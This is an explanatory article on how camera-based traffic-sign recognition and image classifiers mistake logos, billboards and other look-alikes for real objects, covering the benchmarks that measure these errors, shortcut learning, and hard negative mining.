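# How vision systems handle look-alike inputs: traffic signs, confusing negative examples and changing conditions

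## How cars read traffic signs, and what counts as a look-alike

Traffic-sign recognition is a driver-assistance feature. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, software picks out the signs, and the car shows them to the driver or adjusts its speed to them. The first versions, in 2008, read only round European speed-limit signs. Sign reading is now common in Europe because the European Union has required intelligent speed assist on every new car since 2024. This system tells the driver the current limit using camera readings, satellite positioning or both. The signs a car can read still depend on its maker. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* lists four types (speed limit, stop, no entry, and no crossing into the oncoming lane to overtake). General Motors covers only speed limits and takes them from the navigation system, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic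 Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*.

These systems also respond to things that are not signs. A look-alike is an object or picture that shares visible features with a traffic sign but is not a valid sign for the driver, such as a round red restaurant logo or a stop sign printed on a billboard. Several pieces of software between the camera and the brakes determine whether a look-alike causes the car to display a wrong icon, brake or do nothing.

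### One frame, step by step

A camera frame goes first to the detector, the part that locates candidate signs. Very few of the places it checks contain one. In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (2013), Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues worked with frames of 1360 by 800 pixels in which the signs measured 16 to 128 pixels along the longer edge. One method they tried, the Viola-Jones detector, slides a small window across the frame and runs a series of quick tests for light and dark areas at each position. Their smallest window was 24 pixels square and moved by a twelfth of its width. At that size alone, there are about 260,000 windows per frame, and almost all of them show road, sky or wall. A detector that erred on one window in 100,000 would still raise two or three false alarms per frame. Current detectors are neural networks that score the whole frame in one pass, but they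 still have to pick out a few signs from a great many places without one.

The detector passes each candidate to the classifier, which names it. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a competition entry that scaled each cut-out sign to 48 by 48 pixels and had 43 outputs, one per class of sign. Each output gives a confidence score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. In many current systems one network does both jobs, but detection and classification can still fail separately. The network can miss a sign or detect one that isn't there, or it can give a real sign the wrong name.

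The system acts on an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that engineers set in advance. A tracker then links detections of the same object from frame to frame. Stallkamp and colleagues got roughly 5 to 250 images of each sign as their car drove past at 25 frames a second, so a system can wait until it gets the same answer from several frames before reporting it.

The system then compares the camera's reading with the map data. Hana Stolařová, who leads development of this assistant at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz for *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* that the carmaker decides which source the system should give more weight when they disagree. If the system picks the wrong value, the display shows it, and adaptive cruise control may follow it.

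The effect of an error depends on what the car does with its reading of the sign. Euro NCAP's test protocol *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* separates functions that inform the driver of the speed limit, functions that warn, and functions that control the speed. If the car only displays the sign, an error means the driver glances at a wrong icon. According to *交通標識認識システムの普及促進*, from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), some models sound an alarm when the car passes a no-entry sign, so a false "no entry" reading is more of a nuisance in those cars.

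Some cars brake by themselves when they detect a sign or signal. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, describes a car that slows for every stop sign and traffic light it detects, including green lights, and shows a red line on the display where it will stop. The driver presses the accelerator to continue, but at a stop sign this has no effect until the car has stopped. The same presumably applies when the car detects a stop sign that isn't there. Tesla warns on the same page that the feature "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and slow the car unexpectedly.

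### Counting the errors

A positive example is a training or test image that contains a sign, and a negative example is one that contains none. A system can therefore go wrong in two directions. A false positive reports a sign that is not there; a false negative misses one that is. Suppose a system examines 1,000 candidate regions, of which 100 hold a real sign (the numbers are invented):

| | System reports a sign | System reports nothing |
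|---|---|---|
| Real sign (100) | 90 | 10 |
| No sign (900) | 30 | 870 |

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, here 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of real signs that the system reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 96 per cent. It is higher than the other two because most of the answers it counts are the 870 easy negatives, so people who work on detectors rarely quote it.

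Raising the threshold reduces false reports but misses more real signs. With a stricter setting, the same system might report 80 of the real signs and make only 6 false reports, which raises precision to 93 per cent and lowers recall to 80 per cent. Neither figure means much alone. Houben and colleagues' Viola-Jones detector reached a recall of 98.8 per cent in its best category of sign, but at a precision of 10 per cent, or nine false reports for every true one. A fairer summary is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. Many detection papers report mAP@50, which is the mean of these areas over all classes. A detection counts as correct under this measure if its box overlaps the true box by at least half, calculated as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

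### Logos, a billboard and the moon

Tesla owners filmed the best-known false positives. Tesla launched its braking for traffic lights and stop signs in April 2020. Soon afterwards, an owner posted a video of his car starting to slow for a Burger King sign beside a 40-mph road, then carrying on. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reports that Tesla later fixed the error with a software update. *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says the car also stopped, but a language model wrote that summary, so the account of a brief slowdown is safer to rely on.

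The billboard case is better evidence because the error happened repeatedly. Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking on one stretch of road that had no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard there with a large stop sign printed on it. He posted videos in April 2021. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes one in which the car drops from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road.

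In July 2021 another owner filmed a low, unusually yellow moon that his car repeatedly mistook for a yellow traffic light. He wrote that the car kept trying to slow down, though the AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* lists this effect as alleged. A second owner replied with a video of the same scene. Business Insider also mentions owners whose cars mistook the sun for a red light, and a clip of a Tesla confused by a truck hauling traffic lights.

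Honda's cars, like Tesla's, have misread look-alikes. The logo of the Japanese ramen chain Tenkaippin, a red disc with a white brushstroke across it, resembles a no-entry sign, which is a red disc with a white bar. SoraNews24 (2018) collected drivers' photographs from 2017 and 2018 in which Honda dashboards show "no entry" within sight of a Tenkaippin restaurant, in one case while the car was in the restaurant's car park. These cars only displayed the sign. In Honda's manual, *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* says that the car may display signs that "do not exist at all" where signboards or structures resemble real signs in colour or shape.

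These examples show that such errors happen on public roads, in the products of at least two makers. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because people don't film the thousands of times a car passes a burger restaurant without incident, and funny clips are shared more than dull ones. The videos also don't show which part of the system failed. The driver would see the same error whether a threshold was set too low, the detector's training data didn't include that logo, or the tracker accepted a sign after too few frames.

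No equally clear case seems to have surfaced in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent story involves people instead of signs. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc* that a driverless car in London braked hard for actors pictured on the side of a bus. The bus was advertising a film from 2015, so the event itself may be old.

In 2026, Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reported how often three cars displayed the correct speed limit in a test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety body. Over a little more than 4,500 miles, the MG ZS was right for 91.3 per cent of the distance, the Tesla Model Y for nearly 98 and the BMW i5 for 98.4. When Thatcham counted only the moments when the limit changed, the figures fell to 74.3, 82.6 and 90.3 per cent. Most miles contain no change of limit, so a car that keeps showing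 the old number is right for most of the distance, much as the easy negatives inflated the invented system's score above. The cars also displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which is legal in the UK, according to Thatcham. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, attributed some of the Tesla's errors to poorer map data in the countryside and to LED speed-limit signs. Auto Express gives no cause for the illegal limits, which may have come from look-alikes, misread digits or bad map data.

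### Five kinds of input

Reports of such errors tend to lump together inputs that call for different answers.

| Input | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object that resembles a sign | Restaurant logo | No sign |
| Picture of a sign | Stop sign on a billboard | No sign that applies here |
| Real sign easily confused with another class | 30 and 80 km/h limits | The right class |
| Real sign outside the trained classes | Rare or foreign sign | A sign of unknown class |
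| Sign altered on purpose | Stop sign with stickers on it | The original class |

A closer look is enough to tell a logo from a real sign. The Tenkaippin stroke is wobbly, and the Burger King sign has the wrong words on it. A stop sign printed on a billboard can match a real one in every detail, so the clues are around it, in the edge of the poster and the absence of a junction. The truck with the traffic lights is harder still, because the lights were real but out of service. Honda's list of limitations includes a related everyday case, a real speed-limit sign that stands beside the driver's lane but applies to an exit or a side road.

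When the system mistakes one real sign for a similar one, the detector has correctly found a sign, but the classifier has assigned it to the wrong class. Showing the driver 80 instead of 30 is a serious error, but training on non-signs such as burger logos will not fix it.

Real signs outside the trained classes are more common than one might expect. Honda's *About Traffic Sign Recognition System*, for British owners, states that the system is designed for signs in the style of the Vienna Convention, the 1968 treaty that harmonised road signs, and does not cover every country's signs. Even within the convention, the drawings vary. Auto.cz mentions Austria's sign banning motor vehicles, which shows a car that looks like an interwar model. A Czech driver understands it at once, but a computer may not. A system should respond to an unfamiliar sign by reporting that something is there without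 assigning it a meaning. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication* describes a version of this, a separate screen shown when the camera cannot recognise a sign correctly.

Altered signs and signs written from scratch to mislead both involve an adversary. Ismail (2026) reports in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that researchers tried a misleading "Proceed" placard on a driving model in simulations and on a miniature car.

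The literature uses the word "adversarial" in two senses. An adversarial negative is a negative example that somebody chose or made because a model is likely to mistake it for a sign. A folder of restaurant logos would qualify, and the person who fills it may well be the system's own developer. An adversarial example is an input whose details somebody computed, by optimisation, to make a model err. To a human it can look like an ordinary stop sign with some dirt on it. Computing one requires the model itself, its answers to many queries, or a similar model as a stand-in, whereas a person can choose adversarial negatives by eye without any access to the model. The Burger King sign by the roadside is only a look-alike, but it becomes an adversarial negative once an engineer puts a photograph of it into a training or test set to provoke a mistake.

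### What the German benchmarks measured

For years, the standard dataset was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp and colleagues built from about ten hours of daytime driving in 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. They then discarded every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs left, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 cropped images in 43 classes. A model trained only on GTSRB therefore has no training examples from the 27 discarded classes, although those signs also appear on German roads.

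At the final competition in 2011, a committee of convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features from raw pixels, correctly identified 99.46 per cent of the 12,630 test images. Thirty-two people, who divided the same images among them, averaged 98.84 per cent. The best of eight candidates in a trial then worked through the whole set and reached 99.22 per cent. The committee identified about 30 more images correctly than that person did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014), though the people saw only small, sometimes blurred cut-outs without the context a driver has.

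More than 70 per cent of the best person's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly at low resolution. Across most of the methods, errors clustered among signs of the same shape, such as mistaking one speed limit for another, or the exclamation mark of the general danger sign for the traffic-light warning. More than 15 per cent of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a yellow diamond. Half of its images were so overexposed that the yellow had largely gone.

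In 2013 Houben and colleagues remarked that one might regard sign classification as solved, given optimal detection beforehand. That condition assumes the detector has already rejected any look-alikes. Every image in GTSRB shows a real sign, and none of the 43 permitted answers means "not a sign", so the test cannot measure how often a classifier mistakes something else for a sign. Two classifiers could both score 99.46 per cent even if, given the Burger King logo, one returned low scores for every class and the other returned "stop" with full confidence. The cropping also removes most of the evidence that separates a billboard from a signpost, because the images keep a margin of only about 10 per cent around the sign, and the winning team cut even that away.

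The companion test, the German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark (GTSDB), partly fixes this. Houben and colleagues published 900 whole frames with 1,206 signs, recorded near Bochum by day and at dusk, and held back 300 of the frames, with 360 signs, for the test. A detector has to find the signs among houses, cars and advertising. Its precision falls if it draws a box in the wrong place or responds to a sign of the wrong category, for example if a danger-sign detector responds to a speed limit. In the 2013 competition, three teams scored 100 per cent for the area under the curve on prohibitory signs.

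A perfect area means that at some threshold the detector finds every sign of its category in those 300 frames and nothing else. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If 300 independent frames produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about one frame in a hundred, using the standard 95 per cent bound of three divided by the number of trials. At 25 frames a second, that would be a false detection every four seconds on average, although on a real road the errors would come in bunches, whenever something misleading was in view. Houben and colleagues selected their frames for variety of weather, light and road type, so any logos or pictured signs in them are there by chance.

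## Why classifiers accept look-alikes, and how to find the cue they use

Training adjusts a model until its scores separate the positive examples from the negative examples its developers supplied. The model can use any visible feature that separates the two groups, whether or not that feature defines a stop sign. If the negatives are all easy, such as patches of road, sky and wall, almost any feature of a sign will separate them from the positives, and the model will accept a lot of things that aren't signs.

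### A detector with three features

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a toy detector that checks only whether a candidate region is red, is octagonal and contains the word STOP. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The detector multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a fixed number, the bias, to get a sum z. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a confidence between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when z is 0.

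Suppose the positives are ordinary stop signs, which have all three features, and the only negatives are blank backgrounds, which have none. The three features always appear together in this training set, so if their weights start equal, they stay equal during training. Suppose each weight ends up at 4 and the bias at −6. A stop sign gets a score of 4 + 4 + 4 − 6 = 6, a confidence of 0.998, and a blank background gets −6, a confidence of 0.002. The detector classifies every training image correctly. But a red octagon without the word gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, a confidence of 0.88, which is high enough to count as a stop sign under most thresholds.

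More training on the same images barely changes this, because each step moves the weights in proportion to the remaining error. The error on a stop sign was 0.5 at the start, when the confidence was 0.5, and is now about 0.0025, so the steps are about 200 times smaller. Quite different detectors also fit the training images equally well. One with a weight of 12 on redness and none on the other features gives exactly the same confidences on every image, and so does one that uses only the word. All of them would get a perfect score on a test set collected in the same way.

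The developer now adds red octagons without the word as negatives. Many combinations of weights still separate the stop signs from the negatives. A standard choice is the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Long training of a simple weighted sum like this one tends towards that solution. The negatives nearest to a stop sign are now the wordless octagons, which differ from it only in the word, so the margin is widest when all the weight is on the word. With a weight of 12 on the word and a bias of −6, a stop sign still scores 0.998, and the octagons' score drops from 0.88 to 0.002.

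This makes the detector miss some real signs. A stop sign whose word the camera can't read, because of snow, glare or distance, has the same three feature values as a wordless octagon, so it also gets 0.002, when before the change it would have got 0.88. Labelling such signs as positives doesn't solve the problem, because the model then has identical inputs with opposite labels and can only match their proportions. If three in four red octagons with no readable word in the training set are real signs, the model's confidence for all of them settles at about 0.75. To tell the real signs from the others, it needs another feature, such as a pole under the octagon or a junction behind it.

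The added octagons also create a new false positive. The table gives the confidence for each kind of candidate under three training sets.

| Candidate | Blank backgrounds as negatives | Wordless octagons added | Posters with the word added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, or a picture of one on a billboard | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Red octagon, word missing or unreadable | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
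| Round red badge reading STOP | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| White octagon reading STOP | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Plain red object, or plain octagon | 0.12 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| Poster with the word STOP | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Blank background | 0.002 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

After training with the octagons, the detector accepts the word STOP on any poster. If the developer adds those posters as negatives, the maximum-margin weights become 6, 6 and 12, with a bias of −18, and the word alone no longer triggers a detection. In practice, developers find missing negatives by running the model on images without signs and collecting its false alarms. A stop sign pictured on a billboard gets 0.998 in every column. It has the same features as a real one, so no choice of weights can reject it and still accept the real sign.

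Real networks learn their own features from the pixels and have far more of them. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces 2,048 final features per image. Its last layer still takes a weighted sum of these features for each class, so the same reasoning applies.

### Why a classifier names something when nothing fits

A classifier with many classes computes a raw score for each class and usually converts the scores into confidences with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the confidences always add up to 1.

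Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise only three signs (stop, no entry and a 30 km/h limit), and a real stop sign gets raw scores of 10, 4 and 3. Softmax converts these to a confidence of 0.997 for "stop". A red logo that doesn't look much like any of the signs might get 1, −5 and −6. Each score is 9 lower, but the confidence is still 0.997 because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Softmax therefore removes the evidence in the raw scores that the logo was a poor match for all three signs.

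A classifier picks the highest-scoring class even when the scores are nearly equal. GTSRB has 43 classes, so the top class's confidence is at least 1/43, about 2.3 per cent, and the answer is always the name of a German traffic sign. A threshold can reject an answer with such low confidence, but not the logo, which scored 0.997.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-or-dog classifier shown a fox, for which neither label is correct. It distinguishes this from an unfamiliar picture that does have a correct label, such as a dog in a raincoat. For a sign classifier, a restaurant logo is like the fox because no sign label fits it, while a snow-covered stop sign still has a correct label. Developers can make it possible for the model to reject the logo by adding a "none" class or giving each sign its own yes-or-no score, but the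 model still has to learn from negative examples what to reject.

### Shortcuts in real networks

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails when conditions change. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the class, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in those images showed that shape was the intended rule.

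The same thing happens with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray, then relied on how common pneumonia was there. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, much as the steps shrank in the toy detector. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem by itself, because cows stand on grass in large collections too.

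A classifier can confidently accept images very different from its training examples. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this with AlexNet, an early network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered artificial images and kept any that raised the network's confidence in some class. After 5,000 rounds, images built from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88 per cent, similar to that of natural photographs. Some reached 99.99 per cent, although people could not recognise anything in them. Many contained a feature typical of the class. For example, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" was orange on blue.

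These fooling images are adversarial examples because an optimisation produced them, but the classifier accepts them for the same reason it accepts the wordless octagon. Training determines the boundary between classes only where there are examples on both sides. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside a class's region, even if the image looks nothing like the training pictures.

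Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class. New images evolved to fool the retrained network received a median confidence of only 11.7 per cent. The same remedy failed on a small network for handwritten digits, where evolution still produced images accepted with 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers guess that patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. If so, added negatives help when some learnable feature sets them apart from the positives, as in the toy example.

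Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained a small network on GTSRB traffic signs and tested it on inverted images, in which light areas become dark and each colour becomes its opposite. The network's accuracy fell from 98.54 per cent on the original images to 12.66 per cent on the inverted ones (guessing would give about 4 per cent). The accuracy of ten people, who had a picture of each class in front of them, fell only from 98.48 to 97.31 per cent. A network trained on greyscale signs did just as badly as the colour one, so the loss of the familiar red and blue can't be the whole explanation. On a set of everyday objects, accuracy fell less, from 84 to 48 per cent. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to variety. Birds, for example, come in many colours, so a network can't rely on one,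 whereas every no-entry sign has the same red and white.

The 12.66 per cent result shows that the network relied on something other than the outlines people use. It does not measure error rates in traffic, because no road has colour-inverted signs. Later networks are much larger than those in either study and were trained on far more varied pictures. Measuring how much this has helped requires tests built around particular cues.

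### Changing one cue at a time

The most direct test uses matched pairs. A tester takes, say, 200 photographs of stop signs and makes a copy of each with one cue changed. The tester removes the letters in one batch, turns the red to blue in another, and changes the octagon to a circle in a third. The background, size and light stay the same within each pair, so if the classifier gives a different answer, the cause must be the changed cue or traces of the editing. A control batch, with the original letters erased and painted back in, shows whether editing alone changes the answer.

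The result is a false-positive rate for each cue, the share of altered pictures that the system still reports as stop signs. Suppose the rates are 70 per cent without the word, 40 per cent with the wrong shape and 5 per cent with the wrong colour. This system depends heavily on red and makes little use of the word, so its developer should add red objects without the word as negative examples. With 200 pairs, the 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of about six points.

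Changing one cue at a time can mislead, though. The toy detector with equal weights uses all three of its cues, but any two are enough, so it still gives 0.88 after losing any one. A tester might therefore conclude that it ignores all of them. Testing all eight combinations of the cues would reveal that it uses them.

The tester also has to decide beforehand what the right answer is. A stop sign with its letters painted over is arguably still a stop sign, and a careful driver would stop. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test of this kind must have a well-defined intended answer, differ clearly from the training data, and be hard enough that most current models fail. To test how a classifier handles the missing word, a plain red octagon from a shop front is a clearer negative example than a stop sign with its letters painted over.

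Another version makes two cues conflict, as in the cat with elephant skin. A red octagon with a no-entry sign's white bar instead of the word STOP would show whether the classifier relies more on shape or symbol.

Finally, the test needs look-alikes that are absent from the training set, so the split has to be by object, not by photograph. If photographs of one burger chain's sign appear in both the training and test sets, a low false-positive rate may only mean that the detector has memorised that logo. A developer can check for this by keeping whole brands out of training and comparing the false-positive rates on familiar and unfamiliar brands. A rate of 1 per cent on familiar brands and 30 per cent on unfamiliar ones would mean that the model had memorised particular logos.

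### ImageNet-O and Spurious ImageNet

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built a similar test for general image classifiers, ImageNet-O, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It checks whether classifiers become less confident when an object belongs to none of the classes they know. They started from the full ImageNet collection, which has over 20,000 categories, and removed the 1,000 that standard classifiers know. From the rest, they kept pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. A T. rex is a good candidate, for instance, because triceratops is a known class. The test covers 200 of the known classes, including traffic lights.

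The test ranks these 2,000 images of objects outside the 200 classes together with ordinary pictures of the classes, from the classifier's least confident prediction to its most confident. A good classifier would put the outside images first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent for a perfect ranking and 16.7 for a random one. ResNet-50 scored 16.2, so its confidence did not indicate whether an object belonged to one of the classes. The much deeper ResNet-152 scored 18.0, and DeiT-base, which uses the newer transformer design, scored 24.8.

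All these networks date from 2020 or earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against testing models trained on the full collection, since the outsiders come from it. This limits how useful the test is for newer models. Even so, pre-training ResNet-50 on the larger collection raised its score only to 21.9.

ImageNet-O measures whether a classifier accepts images from outside its classes, but it doesn't identify the cue responsible. Matched pairs identify the cue only if the tester has already guessed it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) developed a way to find cues that nobody had suspected. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the features that feed the class's score and split their variation across the training images into separate components. For each of the ten most promising components, they started with a plain grey image and altered it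 to increase the component's value, then set the result beside the five training images with the highest values. If the generated picture for "hummingbird" shows a feeder and no bird, the classifier has probably learned the feeder. A person needed about 45 seconds to review each class, or about 13 hours for all of them. After a second person had checked the results, 322 such cues remained, in 233 classes.

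A feeder was visible in about 15 per cent of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed the same association between feeders and hummingbirds while sorting pictures by eye. It is strong enough that four classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also one of their labels. Neuhaus and colleagues also found that classifiers labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus as koalas.

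The test set Spurious ImageNet contains 75 real photographs of each of 100 of these cues. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue without the object, and at least two of four classifiers had to label it as the object anyway. The score for each class is the chance that a picture of the object gets higher confidence than a picture of the cue alone. For example, a real hummingbird should get a higher "hummingbird" confidence than a feeder. The final score is the average over the 100 classes, where a perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

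| Classifier | Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Score on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, used to select the test | 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from an earlier project | 1,000 classes | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B web images, then 1,000 classes | 88.2% | 0.912 |
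| ConvNeXt-L | 21,000 classes | not given | 0.943 |

("Robust" here means trained to resist adversarial examples.) The two middle ConvNeXt-L rows give the clearest comparison because both networks have the same design. The 21,000 classes include separate ones for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on them has seen feeders labelled as something other than hummingbirds. The wordless octagons gave the toy detector the same kind of negative example. The classifier trained on LAION-2B, a much larger collection, does no better than the best of those trained on the 21,000 labelled classes, which suggests that the right negatives matter more than the amount of data. "Flagpole" and "bookshop" were still badly affected even after the broader training.

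Neuhaus and colleagues also tried to remove the cues by subtracting their contribution whenever it raised a class's score. This raised the robust ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. Several of the answers it newly got wrong were for classes such as "puck", where the cropped test picture often doesn't show the object. The classifier had been using the surroundings to get these right. The gain was much smaller for stronger networks, from 0.910 to 0.913 for ConvNeXt-L.

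### POPE and the objects that usually come along

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also report things that are not there. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a test that asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random ("random"), from the most common objects in the collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture ("adversarial"). An adversarial question is like asking about a stop sign at a junction that has none.

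The choice is based on the errors of models at the time, which often mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. In pictures with a dining table, 56 to 66 per cent of the objects that four models wrongly mentioned were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. The dataset labels 80 kinds of object, so ten chosen at random would account for about 12.5 per cent of these errors.

In 2023 some models did poorly even on the random questions. LLaVA, a well-known open model, answered "yes" to 95 per cent of them and was right 54 per cent of the time. The test was balanced and LLaVA recognised nearly every object that was present, so it must also have answered "yes" to about 91 per cent of the questions about absent objects. Its accuracy was near 50 per cent because it accepted almost anything, not because it was confused.

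The full test has 27,000 questions about 500 pictures from each of three collections, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). *RePOPE* (2025) reports that many models correctly answer over 90 per cent of the questions about present objects and over 90 per cent of those about absent ones. A large part of the apparent error comes from mistakes in the test's labels, which were taken from an older collection whose annotators had overlooked some objects and mislabelled others. *RePOPE* corrects the labels and drops the ambiguous questions, including about a tenth of the adversarial ones. These changes alter the ranking of the models.

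*SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for choosing where in a picture a model should look, shows how many apparent errors can come from faulty labels. After a single view of the picture, its system gave 234 answers that were marked wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, and another 41 belonged to ambiguous questions. That left 56 errors, and 98.0 per cent of the system's single-view answers were correct. The same problem will probably affect tests of sign detectors on street scenes labelled as sign-free. Some scenes will contain a small real sign that the annotators missed, and detecting it will count as a false positive.

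Two papers make the questions harder again. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes, some of which belong to a different object in the same picture. It might ask whether a car is red when only the bus behind it is. An equivalent test for signs would show a white octagon in front of a red lorry, to catch a model that detects red nearby without linking it to the octagon. *DASH* (2025), which calls POPE saturated, instead looks for pictures that show an object's usual surroundings without the object or any of its parts. *RePOPE* recommends using DASH-B, a set with harder negatives of this kind, alongside POPE.

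### When the test was selected against one of the models

A test made from one model's mistakes is unfair to that model. Suppose classifiers A and B each accept 10 per cent of all look-alikes, and half of the pictures that fool A also fool B. If a tester keeps only the pictures that fool A, A will be wrong on all of them and B on half, even though the two have the same error rate on the full set.

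The size of the effect depends on how closely the images fit the model, and it is large for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues made 1,000 fooling images for each of two AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then showed each set to the other network. The other network gave the same label for 64 per cent of the images, but both networks were at least 99 per cent confident for only 6 per cent. When the labels matched, the network the image was made for was more confident in 97 per cent of cases. Only about a fifth of the labels matched between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs.

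Choosing among existing photographs fits a model much less tightly than computing new ones. ImageNet-O's pictures were selected using ResNet-50, which scored 16.2, but AlexNet (15.4) and the smaller ResNet-18 (15.2) scored lower without taking part in the selection. The pictures are therefore hard for other networks too. This doesn't rule out a bias against ResNet-50, because the other two are weaker networks and might have done worse on any such test. The two robust ResNet-50s in the Spurious ImageNet table allow a closer comparison because their ordinary accuracy is nearly the same. The one that helped select the pictures scored 0.630 and the other 0.651. Even if selection explains that whole gap, its effect is small compared with the distance to 0.943.

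The objection is sound, and it matters most when models' scores differ by only a point or two. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing only models that had no part in the selection, or by testing each of two models on pictures selected using the other. POPE avoids it altogether because Li and colleagues chose the adversarial objects by counting which objects appear together in the annotations, without using any model. But such a test doesn't get harder as models improve, and scores on POPE were close to their ceiling within two years.

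Even a fair test of this kind doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary pictures, because its pictures are selected to be difficult. ImageNet-A, a companion to ImageNet-O with difficult pictures of known classes, shows how strict the selection can be. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs. They kept only the 8,925 that ResNet-50 failed to recognise and included 80 of those in the test.

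## Finding confusing negatives and training on them

A developer who knows that a detector relies too heavily on red can photograph red objects, but usually nobody knows beforehand which objects will cause trouble. A developer would probably think of burger logos but not the moon. Hard negative mining finds such objects by running the detector on images without signs and collecting its false alarms, which the developer then adds to the training set as negatives. A negative is hard if the current model gives it a high score for being a sign, so the set of hard negatives changes with every round of training.

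### The mining loop

The method predates today's neural networks. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, needed examples of non-faces. Any square patch of a photograph without a face qualifies, so even a few photographs supplied more patches than they could handle. They started with a small set of non-faces, trained the detector, ran it on random images, added the patches it had mistaken for faces, and trained it again. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy. The final training set had 4,150 faces and 43,166 non-faces.

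A version for traffic signs needs a few more steps:

1. Train a detector on labelled signs and a random sample of background.
2. Run it with a low threshold on images that should contain no signs, and save every region it reports.
3. Merge repeated reports of the same object, then rank them by confidence.
4. Check the top of the list by eye and take out any real signs.
5. Add the rest to the training set as negatives.
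6. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 on new images until few new false alarms turn up.
7. Test the detector on real signs and on look-alikes that played no part in the mining.

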